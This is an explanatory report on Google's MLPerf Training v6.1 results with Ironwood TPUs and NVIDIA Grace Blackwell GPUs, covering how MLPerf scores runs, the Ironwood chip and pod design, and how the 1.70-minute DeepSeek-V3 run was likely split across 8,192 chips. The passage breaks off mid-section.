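# Google's MLPerf Training v6.1 results on Ironwood TPUs and NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs

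## What MLPerf Training measures and what Google published

MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark that times how long a computer system takes to train a given AI model to a set quality. The MLCommons consortium runs it and publishes a new round of results about twice a year. Version 6.1 came out on 16 November 2026, and Google (2026) announced the same day that Google Cloud had ten results in the round. Some used Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and the others used NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell, which combines Grace processors with Blackwell graphics processors (GPUs). TPUs and GPUs are both accelerators, or processors built for the arithmetic of AI, and MLPerf gives the size of a system as its number of accelerators. In one of the ten runs, 8,192 Ironwood chips reached the target quality in 1.70 minutes.

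MLPerf Training rates a computing system by its "time to train", the time it takes to train a model to a fixed point set by MLCommons. That point comes well before a developer would stop training, so the Ironwood run's 1.70 minutes did not produce a finished model. According to NVIDIA (2026), systems built on NVIDIA chips hold the fastest time on all seven benchmarks in the round, so the Ironwood run did not set a record for its benchmark.

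### The ten results

| Benchmark | Chip | Number of chips | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, most likely DeepSeek-V3 671B | Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO (agentic reinforcement learning) | Ironwood | 640 | 18.02 |
| Eight further results, benchmarks not established | Ironwood or Grace Blackwell, split not established | not established | not established |

The model name in the first row is inferred from the scale of the run. DeepSeek-V3 is the largest model in the suite. For its best times in the June 2026 round, NVIDIA lists 8,192 GPUs on DeepSeek-V3 and only 1,024 on Llama 3.1 8B, which is too small to benefit much from thousands more.

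The second row is based on a 17 November news item by the Chinese financial newswire Cailian Press, which 东方财富网 published as *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026). The item attributes all ten results to Ironwood. That cannot be right, because Google's own summary includes both kinds of hardware, and Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, lists Google Cloud among the organisations that entered NVIDIA systems. So at least one of the eight remaining results ran on Grace Blackwell. Ironwood also cannot have covered the whole suite, since Koparkar writes that only NVIDIA's platform had a result on every benchmark.

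### How a score comes about

Blocks and Files' *AI processing speeds continue to improve in MLPerf Training* describes MLCommons as an open engineering consortium that builds benchmarks for AI. Without a common test, chip makers choose the model, settings and stopping point that suit their own product. In IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*, Dave Salvator of NVIDIA compared AI performance without such a test to the Wild West. Salvator has an interest in promoting the benchmark because NVIDIA usually wins it, but his complaint is fair.

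MLPerf tests the full system. MLCommons (2025) describes the suite as stressing models, software and hardware together, so a fast training time may be due as much to the network between the chips, or to how well engineers tuned the program, as to the chips themselves.

For each benchmark, MLCommons specifies a dataset, a quality target and a reference implementation, which is a working program that trains the model in the agreed way. For language models, the target is usually a loss. Text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it assigned to the actual next token, the loss at that position is −ln p. The model's loss is the average over many positions, and it would be 0 if the model always gave the actual next token a probability of 1.

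MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, a web page that sets out the rules and the benchmarks up to version 5.0, gives a target loss of 0.925 for fine-tuning Llama 2 70B. At that loss, the model typically assigns the right token a probability of about 40%, since e^−0.925 is about 0.40. The target for pretraining the much larger Llama 3.1 405B was 5.6, which corresponds to a probability of less than 0.4%, about as good as picking at random among 270 tokens. No developer would release a language model that predicts this poorly, but the target only has to be a point that every entrant must reach and that a careless or corner-cutting run would miss.

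Benchmarks for other kinds of models use different metrics. The recommender benchmark in version 5.0 had a target AUC of 0.8032. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen item a user clicked above a randomly chosen item the user ignored, so random ranking would score 0.5.

MLPerf Training measures wall-clock time, without adjusting for the number of chips used. Timing starts when the system first touches the training data. The program pauses at intervals to check the model on data held back from training, and timing stops at the first check that meets the target. The measured time excludes starting up the machines and preparing the program for them, within limits. This exclusion matters much more for a run of under two minutes than for one of several hours, because getting thousands of chips ready to work together can easily take longer than the shorter run.

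Two training runs of the same program on the same machine can take different amounts of time to reach the target, because the model's parameters start from random values and the data arrives in random order. MLCommons therefore has entrants repeat each benchmark a set number of times, discards the fastest and slowest runs, and averages the rest. In an invented example, a system finishes five runs in 9.6, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 12.5 minutes. MLCommons would discard the 9.6 and the 12.5, so the score would be (10.0 + 10.1 + 10.2) / 3 = 10.1 minutes. The average of all five would be 10.5 minutes, mainly because of the 12.5-minute run.

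MLCommons also corrects for luck. A run may reach the target in fewer epochs (passes through the training data) than the reference implementation needs with the same hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the size of each adjustment. MLCommons then scales the result to the expected number of epochs, so a run that took 9 epochs where the reference needs 10 is scored as if it had taken 10.

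Some noise remains after these steps. MLCommons estimates it at very roughly ±2.5% for imaging benchmarks and ±5% for the others, though it made these estimates for older benchmarks. With a 5% margin, Google's 1.70 minutes could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 1.8, and its 18.02 minutes anywhere from about 17.1 to 18.9. A lead of 2% or 3% over a rival is therefore too small to distinguish from noise, and the second decimal place carries almost no information. Reinforcement learning adds further randomness because the model's attempts at each task are random samples, so the true margin around 18.02 may well be wider.

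Before publication, the other entrants review the results, and they have good reason to examine a rival's code closely. Each row in the published results links to the code behind it. MLCommons sometimes modifies or invalidates a result after publication, and it keeps a public log of these changes.

A time that carries an MLPerf entry number has passed review, but the companies' commentary on it is not reviewed. With the June round, MLCommons released 300-word statements by the entrants, *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), under a notice that they do not reflect its own views. The blog posts in which Google and NVIDIA presented their November results deserve the same caution, because their explanations of why the times are so good are marketing, even if they may be true.

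### Divisions and availability

Entrants choose between two divisions. In the closed division, everyone must train the same model as the reference implementation so that systems can be compared. Entrants can and do rewrite the program for their own hardware, so closed results depend on the quality of the software as well as the chip. The open division, which MLCommons intends for new ideas, allows a different model or training method, so its times are of little use for comparing machines.

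Results also fall into three categories by whether anyone else can get the system:

- Available systems contain only parts that a customer can buy, or rent in the cloud.
- Preview systems must be ready for entry as Available in the next round.
- Research, Development or Internal systems contain experimental hardware or software, or equipment that a company keeps for its own use.

Google has used the preview category before. Blocks and Files reported that Google entered its Trillium TPU, the generation before Ironwood, in version 4.1 as a preview alongside NVIDIA's B200, the first Blackwell GPU in the benchmark.

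Each row in the results lists the organisation, the software, the system, the type and number of accelerators, and the time on each benchmark. Entrants can add measurements of electrical power in extra columns, but there is no column for price. A system can therefore take first place by using more chips than the others, regardless of their cost, so anyone comparing the chips themselves has to account for how many each system used.

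### Pretraining, post-training and mixtures of experts

The benchmarks in version 6.1 differ in the stage of training they imitate and in the kind of model they train.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. After each batch, the training program adjusts the parameters (the numbers that make up the model) to lower the loss. Post-training is all later training, which shapes the pretrained model for use. It includes fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the outcomes, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. When the tasks are jobs such as writing working code, researchers call this agentic reinforcement learning.

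Mixture-of-experts models have changed the hardware requirements of these stages. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead divides many of its layers into separate blocks, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts, sends the token to the few that score highest, and combines their outputs. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion (about 5.5%) are active for any one token, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA стала лидером во всех тестах MLPerf Training 6.0* (2026).

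By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so DeepSeek-V3 needs about 0.22 trillion operations per token, while a dense model of the same size would need about 4 trillion. It needs as much memory for its parameters as the dense model, because the machine must hold all the experts whether or not the current token uses them. At two bytes each, 671 billion parameters take up about 1.3 terabytes, which is more than a single accelerator can hold, and training needs more memory for its working data. The experts are therefore spread across many chips, and layer after layer, tokens must be sent to the chips that hold their selected experts and then back, which is called all-to-all communication. Because each token needs less arithmetic and more traffic between chips, a mixture-of-experts benchmark tests the network at least as hard as it tests the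 processors.

### The seven benchmarks of version 6.1

NVIDIA lists the seven with their model types:

- DeepSeek-V3 671B: pretraining of a mixture-of-experts language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.
- Qwen3.5 397B GRPO: reinforcement learning on a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, until it reaches a set accuracy on coding tasks. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task.
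- gpt-oss 20B: training of a small mixture-of-experts language model from OpenAI.
- Llama 3.1 8B: pretraining of a small dense language model from Meta.
- Llama 2 70B LoRA: fine-tuning of an older and larger dense model, also from Meta.
- FLUX.1: training of a diffusion model, which makes pictures from text by removing noise step by step.
- DLRMv4: training of a recommender, the kind of model that predicts which items a user will choose.

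The Llama 2 benchmark uses LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which makes it far lighter than the model's 70 billion parameters suggest. LoRA freezes the original parameters. Beside a large parameter matrix W, it adds two thin matrices, B and A, and trains only those, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it has 67 million entries. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together have 262,144, or 0.4% as many.

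The benchmarks require such different amounts of computation that a time means little without the benchmark's name. In the June round, NVIDIA's best run on Llama 2 70B LoRA took 0.4 minutes and its best run on FLUX.1 took 17.1 minutes, both on 512 GPUs of the same type. Google's times of 1.70 and 18.02 minutes therefore don't show which of its runs went better.

### What changed since June, and who entered

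Five of the seven benchmarks carry over from version 6.0, which MLCommons published on 16 June 2026. The other two, Qwen3.5 397B GRPO and DLRMv4, replace Llama 3.1 405B and an older recommender, DLRM-dcnv2. Version 6.0 had added DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss 20B, according to MLCommons' *CORRECTION* (2026), a reissued press release, so four of the seven benchmarks were less than six months old in November. Those four include all three mixture-of-experts models in the suite, which had none as late as version 5.0, in June 2025.

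The Qwen benchmark brings reinforcement learning back to MLPerf. An earlier benchmark, Mini Go, trained a model to play the board game Go until it won half its games against a fixed opponent. It was last used in version 2.1. The Qwen benchmark is the first in which the model trains by doing the kind of work that companies now want from AI agents.

This turnover makes it harder to judge trends across rounds. Llama 3.1 405B joined the suite in version 5.0 as its large pretraining test and left after version 6.0. It is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, about eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses. In June, NVIDIA's best times at 8,192 GPUs were 7.07 minutes on Llama 3.1 405B and 2.02 minutes on DeepSeek-V3. The Llama run used a slightly older type of Blackwell GPU and the two benchmarks have different targets, so the gap has several causes, but a good part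 of it must come from the change of test. Comparing a DeepSeek-V3 time from late 2026 with a Llama 3.1 405B time from 2025 would make hardware progress look much faster than it was. The Qwen benchmark has no results from earlier rounds to compare with.

At least 20 organisations entered version 6.1. Koparkar counts 20 that used NVIDIA systems, including cloud providers such as Microsoft Azure, Oracle and CoreWeave, server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and the University of Florida. She names 19, and NVIDIA itself may be the twentieth. The total for the round could be higher, because her count excludes any company that entered only with other chips. Version 5.1 had 20 entrants in total a year earlier, according to the list in insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025).

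NVIDIA also reports that 80% of the entries in the closed division ran on its hardware. The other 20% ran on all other chips, including Google's TPUs, so there are few results to compare Ironwood with except those from NVIDIA and its customers, which include Google Cloud.

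## The Ironwood system and Google's earlier MLPerf entries

Google designed Ironwood for training and inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Up to 9,216 of the chips can work as one machine, called a pod or superpod. Nearly all public information about the design comes from the people who made it. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025) presented the chip in *Ironwood* at Hot Chips, a conference for processor designers. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), written by four Google employees, compares it with the four previous training systems. There is little reason to doubt their counts of parts, but the measures they chose for progress are worth checking.

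### Inside the chip

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. A TPU does this in matrix multiply units, each a square grid of simple cells called a systolic array. Usually, each cell holds one number from the first matrix while numbers from the second flow through the grid. On each clock cycle, a cell multiplies the incoming number by the one it holds, adds the product to a running sum, and passes the incoming number and the sum to neighboring cells. In a grid 512 cells wide, a number fetched once from memory is used in 512 multiplications.

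Ironwood has four of these units. Jouppi and colleagues give their size as 512 by 512 for 8-bit numbers, so together they perform 4 × 512 × 512 × 2, or about 2.1 million, operations per clock cycle, counting multiplications and additions separately. Google's peak figure of 4,614 teraflops (trillion operations per second) then implies a clock of 2.2 GHz. The 16-bit figures don't fit as well, because four 256-by-256 units at that clock would reach about 1,150 teraflops, half of the 2,307 in the paper. One of the 16-bit entries is probably wrong or incomplete.

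These peak rates depend heavily on the number format. Since TPU v2, Google's training chips have used BF16, a 16-bit format with 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the fraction, compared with 5 and 10 in the standard 16-bit format. BF16 gives up precision for range because Google found that range mattered more in neural networks. Ironwood adds hardware for FP8, an 8-bit format that doubles the peak rate and halves the memory each number needs compared with BF16.

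insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025) repeats the common claim that Ironwood has ten times the peak performance of TPU v5p, the previous large training chip. That figure compares Ironwood's 4,614 teraflops in FP8 with v5p's 459 teraflops, which is the same in FP8 and BF16. With both chips in BF16, Ironwood's peak is five times v5p's.

| Per chip, except the last row | TPU v2 | TPU v4 | TPU v5p | Trillium | Ironwood |
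|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in BF16 (teraflops) | 46 | 275 | 459 | 918 | 2,307 |
| Peak in FP8 (teraflops) | none | none | 459 | 918 | 4,614 |
| High-bandwidth memory (GB) | 16 | 32 | 96 | 32 | 192 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 700 | 1,200 | 2,765 | 1,638 | 7,300 |
| Chips per pod | 256 | 4,096 | 8,960 | 256 | 9,216 |

The Trillium column comes from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, the documentation for customers, and the other columns from Jouppi and colleagues.

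High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Ironwood has eight stacks, which deliver 7.3 terabytes per second. To reach its FP8 peak, the chip must perform about 630 operations for every byte it reads from this memory, or its matrix units will sit idle part of the time. TPU v2 needed about 66. Ironwood also has 128 megabytes of much faster memory on the chip, which holds the data currently in use. Most processors manage such memory automatically, but on a TPU the compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, plans in advance what data to move in and out, so much of a TPU's speed depends on the compiler.

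Each chip also has four SparseCores, small processors that typically take up about 5% of the area and power. Google first built them for recommenders, which look up short lists of numbers for each user and item in tables spread over many chips. The large matrix units handle these lookups poorly because they are small and scattered. SparseCores now also run collective operations, in which many chips combine or exchange data. The matrix units can continue computing during these operations, so the chip spends less time waiting for communication. The DLRMv4 benchmark is closest to the SparseCores' original purpose, though it is not established that Google entered it.

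Ironwood is the first TPU with two compute dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package. Each die has two matrix units, two SparseCores and half the package's memory. Jouppi and colleagues stress how little the design has changed since 2017, and count this as a strength because old software carries over to new chips. That is mostly fair, but programmers will notice one change described in Google Cloud's documentation. Software could treat a TPU v4 or v5p chip as one large core with one memory, whereas an Ironwood chip appears as two devices with separate memories, as in TPU v3 and earlier.

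### From one chip to 9,216

Each chip has six links to other chips, and each link carries 100 gigabytes per second in each direction. The links form a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which the last chip of every row connects back to the first, so no chip is at an edge. Routers inside the chips forward the traffic.

A torus works well when chips mainly exchange data with their neighbours. In ordinary training, each chip computes adjustments to the model from its own share of the data, and the chips must then add these up. They can do this by passing partial sums around rings, which keeps all the links busy.

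All-to-all communication, which mixture-of-experts models need, is harder. Jouppi and colleagues put the bandwidth between the two halves of a pod at 76,800 gigabytes per second. If every chip sent data evenly to all the others, half of that data would cross between the halves, and each of the 4,608 chips on one side could send only about 33 gigabytes per second in total, although its six links could carry 600. Within a block of 64 chips, the same calculation gives 200 gigabytes per second per chip. Engineers who train a mixture-of-experts model on TPUs therefore have a strong reason to keep experts that exchange tokens close together.

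The pod consists of blocks of 64 chips, four along each side, which Google calls cubes. Each cube fills a rack, along with the 16 host computers that feed it data. Copper cables connect the chips inside the rack, and 96 optical links, 16 from each face of the cube, lead to optical circuit switches. Tiny movable mirrors in these switches steer light from one fibre into another. Re-aiming the mirrors takes milliseconds and changes which cubes are neighbours. If a machine fails, a spare cube from anywhere in the pod can replace the damaged one and restore the torus.

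This is why a pod has 9,216 chips, or 144 cubes, instead of a power of two. Four 2,048-chip jobs together occupy 128 cubes and leave 16 spare. Google's MLPerf run on 8,192 chips would also fit in 128 cubes.

Google rates the full 9,216-chip pod at 42.5 exaflops in FP8, with 1.77 petabytes of shared memory. An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second, so the peak per chip is 42.5 × 10^18 / 9,216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^15, or 4.6 petaflops, and each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory. The pod figures are the chip's specifications multiplied by 9,216, not measurements of a working pod. The exaflops figure assumes that no matrix unit ever waits for memory or for another chip. It also isn't comparable to the ratings of scientific supercomputers, which usually refer to 64-bit arithmetic, as Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* explains.

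The pod's memory is shared in that a program can address any of it, but a chip accesses its own memory at 7,300 gigabytes per second and the rest of the pod's at 600 at most. In TPU v2, whose basic layout Ironwood keeps, a chip could write to another chip's memory but not read from it, and the software had to prevent clashes.

### What Google's engineers report over five generations

The paper by Jouppi and colleagues covers TPU v2, v3, v4, v5p and Ironwood. It leaves out Trillium, the sixth generation, as a chip focused on inference. From 2017 to 2025, the peak performance of a full system grew 3,600-fold, because a pod had 36 times as many chips and each was about 100 times as fast. These figures compare BF16 performance in 2017 with FP8 performance in 2025. With BF16 in both years, peak performance grew 50-fold per chip and about 1,800-fold per system. Memory bandwidth per chip rose only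 about tenfold.

Systems this large need protection against failures. An Ironwood pod has 2,304 host computers, and when one fails, its four chips become unavailable. If each host were available 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, all 2,304 would be up at once only about 10% of the time (0.999^2304 ≈ 0.10). Jouppi and colleagues say that without the optical switches, hosts would need to be available more than 99.9% of the time for large jobs to run well.

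Goodput measures resilience as the rate of useful training progress after subtracting time lost to failures and recovery. A system that spends 10% of its time recovering has a goodput of 90% of its normal rate. Google reached 93% when it trained Gemini 2.5 on several TPU v5p pods in different data centres. It reached 97%, by a similar measure, when it trained Gemini 1.0 on TPU v4 at a smaller scale. Neither run used Ironwood, so the paper's case for Ironwood's resilience depends on the system's design features.

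Two of those features target silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces wrong numbers without an error message. A self-test engine in the matrix units runs test patterns in the factory and again in the data centre. A replay unit picks vector instructions at random, repeats them on different circuits when there is an idle slot, and checks that the results agree. Jouppi and colleagues write that this doesn't reduce performance and has caught defective chips that every other test missed, but they don't say how many. These features matter in training runs that last for months, but have little bearing on an MLPerf run of under two minutes, in which a failure is unlikely.

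The paper reports a 29-fold gain in performance per watt since TPU v2, or about 15-fold without the switch to FP8. This measure divides peak performance by the chips' rated heat output, and the authors acknowledge its weakness. One of them had recommended elsewhere measuring both performance and power on real workloads.

The paper's carbon figures allow a rough check on the peak performance-per-watt figures. They cover emissions per operation actually used, and the part from electricity depends on measured performance per watt. They imply that Ironwood's performance per watt is about 3.7 times that of v5p. The peak figures suggest 5.6 times, which overstates the improvement by about half.

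A pod's rated power has grown 123-fold since TPU v2, despite better efficiency. XPU.pub, a site that analyses processors, estimated that each Ironwood chip uses about 1 kilowatt, based on Google's statement that a pod needs nearly 10 megawatts. Because all the chips in a training job compute and wait together, power demand can jump by megawatts within seconds or less. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy said at Hot Chips that Ironwood has hardware and software to smooth these swings.

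### Google's earlier MLPerf entries

Google helped found MLCommons and used to win MLPerf benchmarks. *Google demonstrates leading performance in latest MLPerf Benchmarks* (Wang and Selvan, 2021) reports that TPU v4 systems of up to 3,456 chips set records on four of the six benchmarks Google entered in the June 2021 Training round.

By 2024 Google was entering fewer benchmarks. AIwire (2024) reported that Google took part in the June round, where the large language model benchmark covered 1% of the training of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Google had published v5p results only on that benchmark until November 2024, when it added times for an image generator and entered Trillium as a preview.

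The November results show that peak figures can be a poor guide to training speed. On GPT-3 with 2,048 chips, Trillium was only 8% faster than v5p, although its peak performance is twice as high. XPU.pub's *Nvidia and Google Train to Win* called this disappointing. Trillium has a third of v5p's memory, about 60% of its memory bandwidth and two-thirds of its link bandwidth, which probably held it back. Google Cloud highlighted a more flattering result from the same round, Trillium's 99% scaling efficiency at 12 pods, measured from a base of four. Scaling efficiency is the speed-up from adding chips divided by the factor by which the number of chips grew. A slow system can still score well, because the measure only compares it with a smaller version of itself.

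Ironwood has five times the peak BF16 performance of v5p and 2.6 times the memory bandwidth, but the links between chips are no faster. Benchmarks that depend heavily on communication should therefore benefit least from Ironwood.

Google then largely withdrew its TPUs from MLPerf. It entered Trillium in the Inference round of April 2025, but no TPU in the next one, in September. Google is also missing from insideHPC's list of entrants for Training v5.1 that November, when it announced Ironwood's general release. Ironwood did not appear in Inference v6.0 in April 2026 either. In *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, taekim criticized the absence, arguing that a company trying to win customers for its chips ought to take part. However, NVIDIA lists Google Cloud among the partners that entered NVIDIA systems in that round.

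### Ironwood's place in Google's range

Ironwood was no longer Google's newest design when the v6.1 results came out. In April 2026, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, had introduced two successors in *Our eighth generation TPUs*: TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Hale's *Google Cloud unveils eighth-generation TPUs built to support an agentic era* gives 121 exaflops for a full 8t system of 9,600 chips. That is 12.6 petaflops per chip, or 2.7 times Ironwood's peak if both figures use the same number format.

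Two more TPUs followed on 9 November 2026, a week before the MLPerf results. TPU 8i Max has twice the computing power and memory of 8i. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) describes it as a chip for models that process very long inputs, and Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that 8i Max puts two chips in one package. TPU 8tx shares the architecture of 8t but has AMD host processors and an isolated hardware area that protects data and models during use. Google is aiming 8tx at governments and regulated companies.

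In mid-November, Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, listed all four as "coming soon" and Ironwood and Trillium as generally available. Ironwood was therefore the most powerful TPU that ordinary customers could rent at the time of the v6.1 round. The market for it was growing. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counted nearly 100 TPU customers, and Google had begun to let customers install TPUs in their own data centres.

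In the new range, Google recommends 8t for large-scale pretraining and 8i for reinforcement learning and other post-training. It used Ironwood for both kinds of work in MLPerf v6.1.

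## Pretraining on 8,192 Ironwood chips in 1.70 minutes

Google almost certainly set the 1.70-minute time on DeepSeek-V3 671B. The Chinese financial news service 格隆汇 (2026), in an item on Sina, describes Google's results as covering frontier pretraining. The suite's other two language-model pretraining tests, gpt-oss 20B and Llama 3.1 8B, are far too small for that label.

The times also suggest that the benchmark was DeepSeek-V3. NVIDIA holds the fastest time on all seven benchmarks, so one of its systems must have beaten 1.70 minutes on whichever one this was. In June, according to NVIDIA's blog post on that round, its best times were 4.46 minutes on Llama 3.1 8B and 7.43 minutes on gpt-oss 20B. To beat 1.70 minutes, NVIDIA would have needed to become 2.6 times as fast on Llama in five months, or 4.4 times as fast on gpt-oss. It says its newest hardware is 1.6 times as fast per GPU on both.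 On DeepSeek-V3, its best time in June was already 2.02 minutes. In the entrants' statements that MLCommons released that month, Google also wrote that it had deliberately concentrated on DeepSeek-V3, at that time with NVIDIA GPUs.

### The task

The model has already been through DeepSeek's own training, whereas ordinary pretraining starts with random parameters. Under MLCommons's (2026) definition of the benchmark, entrants load a checkpoint (a saved set of parameters) derived from weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

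The model still has something to learn because the benchmark changes its tokenizer, which turns text into numbered tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with DeepSeek's tokenizer, but the benchmark uses one from Llama 3 with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The same number now stands for a different piece of text, so the model's input is at first close to scrambled text. Much of what the model learns during the run is probably how to apply its existing knowledge to the new vocabulary.

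The scrambling also causes the router to send too many tokens to some experts and too few to others. In MLCommons' trials, this kind of imbalance lasted for about half of the benchmark's running time, though it would hardly matter in months of real training. The task force that built the benchmark therefore trained the checkpoint for 50 steps in advance, which keeps the load on the experts balanced for more than 98% of the run.

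The training text comes from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. Each step must use at least 15,360 sequences, or about 63 million tokens. Timing stops when the loss on held-out text falls to 3.6. At that loss, the model typically gives the right token a probability of 2.7%, which is poor for a model of this size, probably because of the unfamiliar vocabulary.

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three contain experts. Each of those layers has 256 experts for the router to choose from, according to DeepSeek's technical report. MLCommons gives the number as 160, which must be a mistake, because it also describes spreading a layer's experts evenly over 64 GPUs. That works with 256 experts (four on each GPU) but not with 160. The router picks eight experts per token, and one further expert processes every token. To keep the load even, the training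 program adds a bias to each expert's score and keeps adjusting it according to how many tokens the expert receives. Entrants may not save memory by capping the number of tokens an expert accepts, so a chip has to process every token routed to its experts, however many there are.

The model's attention, the part of a layer in which each token draws on earlier ones, uses a compressed form of the data about those tokens, which reduces the demand on memory. The model also predicts the next two tokens instead of one, which adds computation to every step.

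### How much of a full training run this is

In FP8, 8,192 Ironwood chips at their peak of 4,614 teraflops perform about 3.8 × 10^19 operations per second. Over 102 seconds (1.70 minutes), that comes to 3.9 × 10^21 operations. According to its technical report, DeepSeek pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, this took

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

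Even if every chip ran at its peak throughout, the same system would need 24 hours for the full pretraining, so Google's 1.70-minute run was at most about 0.12% of it.

The real share is smaller, because no system trains at its peak. NVIDIA's figures for its GB300 GPUs allow a rough estimate. NVIDIA reports that each GPU processed 6,338 tokens per second on DeepSeek-V3 with its June software, and its figures imply about 5,000 with the software from three months earlier. In the June round, 2,048 of these GPUs reached the target in 5.54 minutes. At those speeds, they would have processed between 3.4 and 4.3 billion tokens, or 54 to 69 steps at the minimum batch size. Even if DeepSeek had used that batch size throughout its own training, it would have needed about 235,000 steps.

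If the Ironwood run needed a similar number of steps, each took between 1.5 and 1.9 seconds, and the run covered 0.02% to 0.03% of the tokens in DeepSeek's pretraining. At that pace, training on the full 14.8 trillion tokens would take four to five days if nothing failed. DeepSeek reported that its pretraining took 2.66 million GPU-hours on 2,048 of NVIDIA's older H800 GPUs, or about 54 days.

The companies' publicity obscures this. In June, the cloud provider CoreWeave titled its blog post with the claim that it trains DeepSeek-V3 in two minutes, which is wrong if taken literally. NVIDIA wrote that its platform can shorten training cycles from several months to minutes or hours, but no system in MLPerf could complete such a cycle in minutes for a model like DeepSeek-V3.

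### Dividing one step among thousands of chips

In a training step, the model first predicts the tokens in the batch (the forward pass). The program then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss (the backward pass). It averages these results, called gradients, over the batch before adjusting the parameters.

The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism. Several copies of the model each process different sequences, then combine their gradients. A copy of DeepSeek-V3 is far too big for one chip. A common recipe uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its gradient and the running averages used to update it. That comes to 10.7 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 56 Ironwood chips and leave no room for working data. So a copy takes up roughly one cube of 64 chips. With one copy per cube, 8,192 chips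 would hold 128 copies, and each copy would process 120 sequences per step.

The chips within each copy then have to divide its work. In *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*, Jajoo, Mehta and colleagues favour fully sharded data parallelism. Each chip permanently stores only a slice of every layer. Just before a layer runs, the chips send each other their slices, use the complete layer and then discard what they received. The Google engineers tried this on a 110-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 64 chips. It beat a layout that gave each chip its own experts, because that layout's all-to-all traffic created a bottleneck they could not remove.

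That finding can't apply unchanged to the MLPerf run. With full sharding alone, every chip would have to receive all 671 billion parameters twice per step, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. At one byte per parameter and a combined 600 gigabytes per second over all six links, this would take 2.2 seconds, longer than the estimated length of the whole step, and sending the gradients would add to that. Google must have found a way to move fewer parameters, most likely by keeping the experts on fixed chips and sending the tokens to them.

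This is expert parallelism, and a similar estimate suggests how far apart the experts can be. With the minimum batch, each of the 8,192 chips has 7,680 tokens per step. In each of 58 layers, a chip sends the 7,168 numbers that represent each token to eight experts and gets as many back from each, and the backward pass repeats both transfers. At one byte per number, this is about 100 gigabytes per chip per step. Within a cube, where an all-to-all exchange can run at about 200 gigabytes per second per chip, the transfers take half a second, and the chips can do much of this while they compute. If the traffic were spread evenly over a whole pod, it would run at about 33 gigabytes per second per chip and take three seconds.

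Expert groups on Ironwood therefore belong inside a cube. NVIDIA systems have the same constraint at almost the same size. CoreWeave's scheduling software keeps each expert group within one rack of 72 GPUs when possible, since connections are fastest there. MLCommons describes a scheme for its reference program that spreads the experts over 64 GPUs in eight nodes (servers) and sends each token to at most four nodes.

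Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication between chips, which then have to exchange partial results in every layer. Jajoo and colleagues show that this suits Ironwood badly because a chip can perform about 11,500 operations in the time it takes to move one byte along one dimension of the torus. A four-way split is worthwhile only if the layer's inner dimension exceeds four times that number, or 46,000. Both Llama 3 70B, at 28,672, and the dense layers of DeepSeek-V3, at 18,432, are below this threshold. A two-way split inside a single chip works better because the connection between the two dies is six times as fast as an ordinary link. The engineers used such a split, and also divided each sequence between chips, to train a smaller model on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Dividing sequences of 4,096 tokens brings little benefit.

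Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth. One group of chips holds the first few layers, the next group holds the following ones, and the sequences pass from group to group. This needs little communication, but the later groups are idle at the start of each step and the earlier ones at the end. The slowest group also limits the speed of the whole pipeline. DeepSeek-V3 is hard to divide evenly because its first three layers differ from the rest and predicting tokens adds work at the end. NVIDIA reports that it reduced the imbalance between groups to less than 1% for the June round, which made training 4% faster.

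### Why more chips bring less and less

The rules require a batch of at least 15,360 sequences, and MLCommons designed the benchmark for batches of 15,000 to 18,000. The minimum batch gives each chip 7.5 sequences when there are 2,048 chips, but fewer than two when there are 8,192. Each chip then has less to compute, while many of the delays stay the same length.

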